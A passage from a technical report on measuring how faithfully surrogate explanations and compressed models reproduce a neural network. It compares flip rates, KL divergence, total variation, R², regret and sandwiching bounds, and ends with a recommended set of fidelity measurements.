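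*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared compressed chat models with the originals on benchmarks with right and wrong answers. It defined a flip as an answer that changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Under six ways of rounding the weights and activations, accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The flip rate used here also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. On multiple-choice tasks, including these would raise the paper's figures by 20% to 40%.

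Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Models are less confident when they are wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. This helps offset the fact that a model usually has more right answers to lose and that a changed wrong answer may well still be wrong. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average gap between the probabilities of the two most probable options was 0.76 when the answer was correct and 0.43 when it was not. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

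On MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flip rate. So when compression is the only source of error and the questions stay the same, the two measures rank the models almost identically.

Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested whether KL divergence also predicts benchmark scores, using 28 compressed versions of one language model and 41 of another. Among the versions closest to the original, the rank correlation between KL divergence and average score was 0.00 for the first model and −0.24 for the second, neither statistically significant. This result is partly circular because they chose the cut-off for "closest" so that the correlation would not be significant. However, a cut-off based only on benchmark scores gave correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. Agreement on the most likely token predicted scores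 no better than KL divergence did.

This is because a benchmark score depends on gains minus losses, while KL divergence tracks gains plus losses. KL divergence had correlations of 0.94 and 0.55 with the total number of changes in the same two groups. In an extreme case from Felicio, two ways of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B produced the same KL divergence on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Failing to separate gains from losses is a serious fault in a measure for choosing a compressed model, but not in one for judging how faithfully an explanation copies the network.

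### From KL divergence to a flip rate

Felicio examines how many changed decisions a given divergence implies, using 802 altered copies of 19 open language models and five collections of text. The nine types of alteration include rounding, removing weights or layers, and adding random noise. At each position in a text, the original and the altered copy receive the same preceding words. Felicio records the KL divergence and total variation between their next-token predictions, and counts a flip if their most likely tokens differ.

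For one model on one collection, the flip rate is nearly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. If the logit errors have typical size $\epsilon$, a flip requires a margin of about $\epsilon$ or less, and the share of positions with such a margin is proportional to $\epsilon$. The KL divergence is proportional to $\epsilon^2$ by the small-error formula, so reducing it to a quarter only halves the number of flips. Reducing the missing share of variance to a quarter has the same effect under the Gaussian estimate.

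The fitted exponents range from about 0.46 to 0.58; an exact square root would give 0.5. The relation holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25 nats, beyond which the flip rate increases faster. Models trained to tolerate rounding had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL divergence of ordinary models rounded in the same way, but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate, as the square root predicts.

The constant of proportionality ranges from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats can mean a flip rate from 1.3% to 5.7%. Most of this variation arises because KL is averaged over positions before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the second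 should have about half as many flips. GSM8K resembles the second text, because most tokens in a worked solution are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

Total variation grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ at every position, so averaging does not distort it in this way. The ratio of flip rate to total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the altered copies. With a constant fitted separately for each model and text, total variation and the square root of KL predict flips about equally well, with median errors of 1.6% and 2.4%. They differ when one compares results across texts or models. Felicio took all pairs of altered copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the smaller divergence.

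| Pairs compared | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text collection | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different collections | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Across models and collections | 10.8% | 1.3% |

Felicio also made some predictions before running the tests. On a new collection of computer code, the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. Three predictions about KL each failed for at least half of the models. In another test with three new models, the ratio on code was 0.91 for one model. Predictions carried from one collection to another had median errors of 9.5% to 15.6% for total variation and 34% to 53% for KL. Total variation is the better guide to flips here, though not an exact one.

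Exact ties complicate counting flips. In the usual 16-bit format, between 0.15% and 6.2% of positions had two tokens tied for the top logit, with a median of 1.2%. When the alteration is tiny, these ties account for most of the flips, so Felicio recomputed the logits in 32-bit precision for every analysis of margins.

### Why total variation need not match a truncation's flip rate

Total variation and flip rate are comparable only if they describe the same set of alternatives. The results of Qamar and colleagues seem to contradict a ratio near one between the two, but they measured them over different sets. They computed total variation on the first token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary, and took the model's answer to be the option with the highest average log-probability per token. Probability can therefore move between tokens that don't affect the answer. For Teuken-7B rounded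 to 4 bits, they report a total variation of 0.56 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only 4.8% of answers flipped. For Mistral-7B, 3.3% flipped at a total variation of 0.009.

Even then, whether the flip rate matches the average total variation depends on how the margins and errors are distributed. With two classes, they match if margins are spread evenly with density $\rho$ and the errors $\delta$ in the logit difference are independent of the margin and equally likely in either direction. An output flips when the error pushes it towards the threshold by more than the margin, so the flip rate is $\tfrac12\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|$. The total variation at a margin $m$ is about $p(1-p)|\delta|$, where $p$ is the probability of the more likely class. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of $p$, so its integral over $m$ from zero to infinity is the rise in $p$ from 1/2 to 1, which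 is 1/2. The average total variation is therefore also $\tfrac12\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\delta|$.

Felicio reports that real models depart from this in two ways that largely offset each other. Small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also exchange probability, which lowers it. Adding independent random noise to the original logits predicts the ratio with a median error of about 3%, so the agreement comes from noise-like errors and the shape of these models' predictions.

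The same is not guaranteed for a truncation. In the jointly Gaussian case with an R² of 99%, the flip rate is 3.2% whatever the scale of the logits. If the logit difference has a standard deviation of 10, the total variation is about 0.031, close to the flip rate, and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. If the standard deviation is 1, most margins are small, the total variation is about 0.016 and the KL divergence is 0.001 nats. In the counterexample, the flip rate is four times the total variation, and in the majority example it is zero while the total variation is 0.10. Felicio recommends counting flips directly whenever one can run both models on the task, since this takes no more work than computing a divergence. With a truncation, one can nearly always run both.

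## Choosing a fidelity measure by what the explanation is used for

A flip rate cannot replace the energy explained, because very different formulas can all have a flip rate of zero. For the majority of three bits, the sum $5x_1+4x_2+3x_3$ has the right sign on all eight inputs, since any two of its weights add up to more than the third. But its unequal weights make $x_1$ look more important than $x_3$, although the three bits are interchangeable. Squared error removes this ambiguity because only one linear function minimizes it, the one with a weight of 1/2 on each bit.

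### What the energy explained does well

Each term adds the same amount to the energy explained whatever other terms the truncation keeps, so we can calculate how much each group of inputs contributes. The flip rate can't be divided among terms in this way. In the majority example, adding the second linear term left the flip rate unchanged, and adding the third removed every error.

Energy explained also takes little computation to estimate. If $f$ has mean square 1, averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over 10,000 random inputs gives the coefficient with a standard error of at most 0.01, whether the network has 20 inputs or 20,000. The mean squared residual on a sample estimates the total energy of the dropped coefficients, so there is no need to compute them individually.

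The sample must not be the one used to estimate the coefficients, though. Suppose the network is a single parity of three out of 100 inputs, so that all 5,051 coefficients up to degree 2 are zero. If we estimate them from 10,000 inputs, each estimate is off by about 0.01, and the squares of the estimates add up to about 0.5, so about half of the energy appears to lie at low degree. On new inputs, the estimated truncation has an R² of about −0.5, which shows that this is wrong.

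The last advantage is that energy doesn't depend on a decision threshold. For a given input, $f$ and $g$ fall on opposite sides of a threshold $t$ exactly when $t$ lies between them, and the thresholds that do so cover a length of $|f-g|$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$\int \text{flip rate}(t)\,dt=\mathbb{E}|f-g|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[r^2]} .$$

A small squared error limits the flip rate averaged over thresholds, though it constrains the rate at any particular threshold very little. At an R² of 99%, the root mean square error is a tenth of the output's standard deviation, so the average flip rate over any range of thresholds four standard deviations wide is at most 2.5%. The counterexample $10.1+10x_1+0.5\chi$ has a flip rate of 25% only if the threshold lies between −0.4 and 0.6 or between 19.6 and 20.6. These intervals cover 2 of the 21 units that its outputs span, and the truncation causes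 no flips at any other threshold.

R² is a sensible choice when people use the output itself, or when they have not yet settled on a threshold. For example, *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fits surrogates to measured features of the text to explain a transformer that scores written work, and it interprets a surrogate only after checking how well it reproduces the scores. R² values of 0.81 to 0.95 leave 5% to 19% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and the paper treats its feature scores as describing only the explained part.

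### Finding the highest-scoring input

Sometimes a user wants the surrogate to find one input, such as the one with the highest output. The result depends on the top of the surrogate's ranking, and an error there barely changes a fidelity measure averaged over all inputs.

Ma and Zhao (2026) study this problem in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* for surrogates of costly experiments in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. They do not consider explanations of neural networks, but their mathematics applies to any surrogate. They measure a choice by its regret, which is the best true value available minus the true value of the candidate chosen.

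Their main construction takes $N$ candidates, half with a true value of 1 and half with 0. The surrogate is exact except at one of the zeros, where it predicts $1+\beta$ for some positive $\beta$. The squared errors sum to $(1+\beta)^2$ and the squared deviations from the mean to $N/4$, so

$$R^2=1-\frac{4(1+\beta)^2}{N}.$$

With 10,000 candidates and $\beta=0.1$, R² is 99.95%, but the surrogate ranks first the candidate it predicted wrongly, whose true value is 0. The regret is therefore 1, the largest possible. A high R² is also not necessary for picking the best candidate. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 3, it picks the right one even though its R² is −7.

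A truncation cannot have a negative R², but both failures also occur for truncations. Suppose a network takes 21 fair $\pm1$ inputs and returns their sum, except that it returns −21 when all of them are $+1$. Its degree-1 truncation has an R² of 99.996% and, with the threshold at 0, makes the wrong decision on only one of about two million inputs. But the truncation ranks that input highest, and no input has a lower true output. Conversely, suppose a network returns 1 when ten inputs are all $+1$ and 0 otherwise. Its degree-1 truncation has an R² of only $10/1023$, or about 1%, but still ranks the right input first.

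When a surrogate is used to choose the best candidate from a pool, its fidelity should be measured by how well it preserves the candidates' order. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

In the jointly Gaussian case, a truncation does much better than these examples. Its residual is then independent of its output, so choosing the highest prediction does not favour inputs with large errors. The best of 1,000 random inputs is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the input with the highest truncated prediction is on average $3.24\sqrt{R^2}$ above it, so the expected regret is 0.02 standard deviations at an R² of 99% and 0.43 at 75%. Errors that are independent of the true values are worse, because choosing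 the highest prediction then favours overestimates. If 1,000 candidates are all equally good and the surrogate's errors are independent Gaussians, the highest prediction is too high by an average of 3.24 times the errors' standard deviation. Ma and Zhao show that this excess grows as $\sqrt{\ln N}$, where N is the number of candidates.

One study tested R² on three design tasks in which every candidate's true value was known. Two involved choosing settings for standard machine-learning models, with 1,152 and 576 candidates, and the third used a public collection of 15,625 small image classifiers. The study fitted 432 surrogates, let each choose from random pools of 100 candidates, and compared its regret with three diagnostics. The first two were R² and how often the surrogate ranks two random candidates in the wrong order when their true values differ by more than a set tolerance. The third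 was an audit that imitates actual use. It draws a pool, lets the surrogate choose, draws one more candidate at random, and checks whether the new candidate beats the chosen one by more than the tolerance.

On the two smaller tasks, the rank correlation between R² and regret ranged in magnitude from 0.59 to 0.80. On the image classifiers, it was 0.38 when the surrogates had learned from a representative sample and 0.33 when they had learned only from below-median candidates. Across all three tasks, the correlation between reversed pairs and regret ranged from 0.56 to 0.86. The correlation between the audit and regret ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 with thousands of rounds, and from 0.80 to 0.94 with the 120 rounds that Ma and Zhao recommend. They caution that a strong correlation is expected for the audit because it samples almost the same quantity it predicts. The weak correlation for R² on the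 image classifiers is more informative.

Individual fits also differed in ways that average error rates did not show. Two linear surrogates fitted by the same method overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than the tolerance. When each was used to choose candidates from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

In Ma and Zhao's applications, finding each true value can require an experiment. With a neural network it takes one run, so anyone who uses a truncation to find inputs with extreme outputs can run the network on the truncation's top candidates. This shows whether those candidates are as good as predicted, but not whether there are better ones outside the list.

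### Guarantees for individual inputs

Even a flip rate of 1% does not say which decisions are wrong. A guarantee for each input requires bounds on the network that hold everywhere, and sandwiching polynomials provide them. As Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, define them, these are two polynomials of low degree that satisfy

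$$p_{\text{down}}(x)\le f(x)\le p_{\text{up}}(x)\quad\text{for all }x$$

and have a small average gap between them. If both are positive at $x$, the network's output must be positive there, and if both are negative, it must be negative. Where their signs differ, the explanation abstains.

With $\pm1$ inputs, every parity is $+1$ or $-1$, so the error of a truncation $g$ is at most $B$, the sum of the absolute values of the dropped coefficients. The network therefore always lies between $g-B$ and $g+B$, and this pair of bounds is called a sandwich. In the counterexample, $B=0.5$. When $x_1=+1$, the bounds are 19.6 and 20.6, which are both positive, so the decision is certain. When $x_1=-1$, they are −0.4 and 0.6, which have opposite signs, so the decision is undetermined. The truncation alone gets a quarter of the decisions wrong, while the sandwich gets none wrong but leaves half of them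 undetermined. For the spectrum with 99% of its energy at degree 1 and 1% at degree 100, $B=0.1$, and the sandwich determines every decision except on the 8% of inputs that sum to zero.

This simple construction fails when the dropped energy is spread over many terms. If a million equal coefficients share 1% of the energy of a function with mean square 1, each is 0.0001, but together they give $B=100$. The true residual may never come close to 100, but proving that requires knowing how the terms combine.

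For a function with values $\pm1$, a lower bound above −1 proves that the value is $+1$, and an upper bound below $+1$ proves that it is −1. An input is undecided if neither bound determines the value, and the gap between the two polynomials is then at least 2. If the average gap is $\varepsilon$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the inputs can be undecided.

A small gap requires a high degree. *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) proves that a degree of order $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to achieve an average gap of $\varepsilon$ for any linear threshold rule on fair $\pm1$ inputs. It also cites an earlier result that majority needs a degree of at least order $1/(\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon))$. According to *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026),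 linear threshold rules require a degree of order $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, this is a degree of 100 for an average gap of 0.1 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.01.

Such a polynomial can still be readable. With Gaussian inputs, both bounds for a threshold rule can be functions of one variable, the weighted sum that the rule compares with its threshold, so one can plot them as two curves. This is no longer possible if the decision combines several thresholds. For arbitrary functions of $k$ thresholds with Gaussian inputs and a gap of 0.1, Klivans and colleagues reduce the known degree from exponential in $k$ to about $k^5$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ten thresholds, this is still a degree of about 100,000.

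Much of the required degree comes from approximating a jump, not from the guarantee. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, note that many well-studied function classes need about the same degree for a sandwich as for a small average absolute error. One exception is the AND of $k$ thresholds, for which the degree known to suffice for a small average error grows only logarithmically with $k$, while the sandwich of Klivans and colleagues needs about $k^3$.

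A sandwich also transfers better to new inputs than an average error does, because the bounds hold at every input, whatever the distribution. The gap between them is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs up to its degree. Gollakota and colleagues use this to test whether a sample's low-degree moments are close enough to those of the assumed distribution. If they are, a gap that is small on average under that distribution is also small on average over the sample. For masked prompts, R² on random masks gives almost no information about the full prompt, but one could evaluate the two bounds at the full prompt and check whether they settle the decision.

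*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) applies a related construction to flip rates. On Gaussian data, two linear classifiers with thresholds at zero disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by $\pi$. The earlier Gaussian estimates rely on this formula. The test takes a data set and one such classifier. If the data pass, the formula holds on them for every possible second classifier, to within 1% of its value plus a small constant. The test checks low-degree moments within thin slices of the data, because trying every second classifier would take exponentially long.

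These theorems cover thresholds and other geometric functions with a known form. Using a sandwich on a trained network would require a proof that the two bounds hold at every input, which sampling can't provide.

### Claims about the reasons for a decision

An explanation is often supposed to tell why the network gave an answer, for example which sentence of a text it relied on. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, separate this from agreement on the answer. Their surrogates are whole language models, and they ask whether an open model, whose internals researchers can inspect, can explain a closed one. They compare two models at three levels:

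- Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between the models' log-odds (the logit difference between two possible answers).
- Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the changes in log-odds when one sentence or word is removed.
- Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities, such as attention weights or the direction in which a removal shifts the final hidden state.

They tested eleven models on BoolQ. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

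| Prompts and removals | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts, removing sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| All prompts, removing words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| Correct answer "True", removing sentences | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "False", removing sentences | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

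The first two rows suggest that models agree on answers more than on reasons, but most of this difference disappears among prompts with the same correct answer, and it reverses when both models are right. Prompts with different correct answers form two separate clusters of log-odds, so two models that both tell the clusters apart will correlate well even if they agree on nothing else. Chlenski and colleagues note that the prompts both models get right are a selected subset. The two kinds of fidelity measure different things, and neither is a reliable guide to the other.

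For a truncation with fair $\pm1$ inputs, prediction fidelity equals R². If we flip one random entry of a random input, attribution fidelity equals the share of total influence that the truncation keeps. For the 99-to-1 spectrum, prediction fidelity is 99% and attribution fidelity is 50%. Chlenski and colleagues remove parts only from complete prompts, which is closer to what a user wants to know but covers far fewer inputs.

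The internal comparisons show that similar mechanisms also don't always imply similar reasons. Average attention weights had a median squared correlation of 0.904 between open models, but one model's attention was almost uncorrelated with another's attributions (0.005). Removing a sentence shifted two models' hidden states by similar amounts (0.843), but there was little agreement in how far the shifts pointed towards one answer or the other (0.201).

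A truncation of the network's output cannot support claims about mechanism, because two networks that return the same output on every input have the same coefficients, even if they compute that output differently. To find out how a network computes its answer, researchers have to intervene on its internal parts or expand the outputs of those parts separately.

For claims about which inputs matter, one can test the predicted effect of a change directly. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a measure by Yeh and colleagues called infidelity. Their version predicts changes from one score per input. For a surrogate $g$ and a random change that turns $x$ into $x'$, the corresponding quantity is

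$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((g(x)-g(x'))-(f(x)-f(x'))\big)^2\Big].$$

The result depends on the choice of changes, just as R² depends on the choice of inputs. Removing one sentence, swapping a name and adding noise to every input are different tests. A Sobolev error applies the same idea to very small changes in continuous inputs.

An average over prompts can hide the ones on which an explanation works. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. The prediction was right 82% of the time on the third of prompts where Qwen's own answer depended strongly on one sentence, and 47% of the time on the rest. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify the prompts where the prediction was more accurate.

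### Claims about the task

A faithful explanation of a network need not be a good explanation of the data. Suppose the target is $3x_1+x_2x_3$ and the network has learned it perfectly. The linear truncation $3x_1$ explains 90% of the network's variance, but it is also the best linear model of the data, so the 10% it misses is everything the network adds to linear regression.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) looked for this effect in small trained networks. He measured fidelity as the R² of the best linear fit to the network's output and tested the same fit against the true values. On a data set of medical insurance costs, fidelity was 0.92.

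| Model | R² on the true insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate captured none of the network's gain over linear regression and even did worse than linear regression, though the second finding needs some caution. If both linear fits were exact and all the figures came from the same distribution, the surrogate's extra error over linear regression would equal the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. The network's error is 13% of the variance and the surrogate falls 11 percentage points short of linear regression, so nearly all of the network's error would have to be linear. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² to 0.98. Differences in fitting or in the test sample are a more likely cause of much of the gap.

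Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that group and in the richest tenth of districts. Its typical error was 38% larger than the network's in the middle group but 9% smaller in the richest tenth, where the network predicted prices much less accurately. As with modular addition, a simpler function can predict more accurately than the network it approximates, and we can't tell from fidelity when this happens.

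### Uses, measures and blind spots

There is no agreed protocol for evaluating explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found 362 relevant publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups. The pairings in the following table are a synthesis of the results discussed so far, not a published standard.

| Use of the explanation | Suitable measure | Blind spot |
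|---|---|---|
| Dividing the output among groups of inputs | Energy of each term | Effects near a particular threshold |
| Reproducing a numerical output | R² and root mean square error on fresh inputs | Rare large errors, other input distributions |
| Reproducing decisions | Flip rate | Changes in confidence |
| Reproducing probabilities | KL divergence or total variation | Decisions between nearly equal classes |
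| Predicting the effect of a change | Squared error in the predicted change | Changes of a kind not tested |
| Finding the highest-scoring input | Regret in simulated selections | Inputs outside the pools |
| Guaranteeing single decisions | Share of inputs settled by a sandwich | Nothing on the remaining inputs |
| Describing how the network computes | Interventions on internal parts | Parts left untouched |
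| Learning about the task | Accuracy on true labels, compared with a simple model | Faithfulness to the network |

Many explanations serve several of these purposes, or their authors do not know how readers will use them. In those cases, four measurements would cover the most common failures. This set is also the report's own synthesis, although each measurement is already in use somewhere.

1. **R² on fresh inputs, with their distribution.** A full statement would be "R² of 0.95 on random masks that hide half of the words". If readers will apply the explanation to other inputs, such as complete prompts, those need their own figure.
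2. **The flip rate by margin band and by class.** The margin bands separate near-ties from clear errors. Separate rates for each of the network's decisions show whether the truncation fails on a rare one. If the explanation may abstain, the share of inputs it covers belongs here too.
3. **The mean KL divergence from the network's probabilities.** It registers changes in confidence that leave the decision intact.
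4. **A perturbation test.** It compares predicted and actual changes in the output for the kind of change that the explanation is supposed to describe.

The counterexample shows how these figures work together. Let $\chi$ be a parity of 100 inputs, and keep the threshold at 0.

| Measurement | Result for the truncation $10.1+10x_1$ |
|---|---|
| R², fair independent inputs | 99.75% |
| Flip rate, all inputs | 25% |
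| Flip rate at margins below 1 (half of the inputs) | 50% |
| Flip rate at margins above 19 (the other half) | 0% |
| Flip rate where the network's decision is positive | 0% |
| Flip rate where the network's decision is negative | 100% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.015 nats |
| Change when $x_1$ flips | 20 in both |
| Change when any other input flips | 1 in the network, 0 in the truncation |

The truncation gets every negative decision wrong, which neither its R² nor its overall flip rate shows. The margin bands and the low KL divergence show that these decisions are near-ties. The perturbation test shows that the errors occur because the truncation does not respond to 100 of the 101 inputs.

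All four measurements can use the same sample, though the perturbation test also needs extra runs on altered inputs. The breakdown by class determines how large the sample has to be. A class that makes up 1% of 10,000 inputs has only 100 of them, so a flip rate of 20% within it has a standard error of 4 percentage points.
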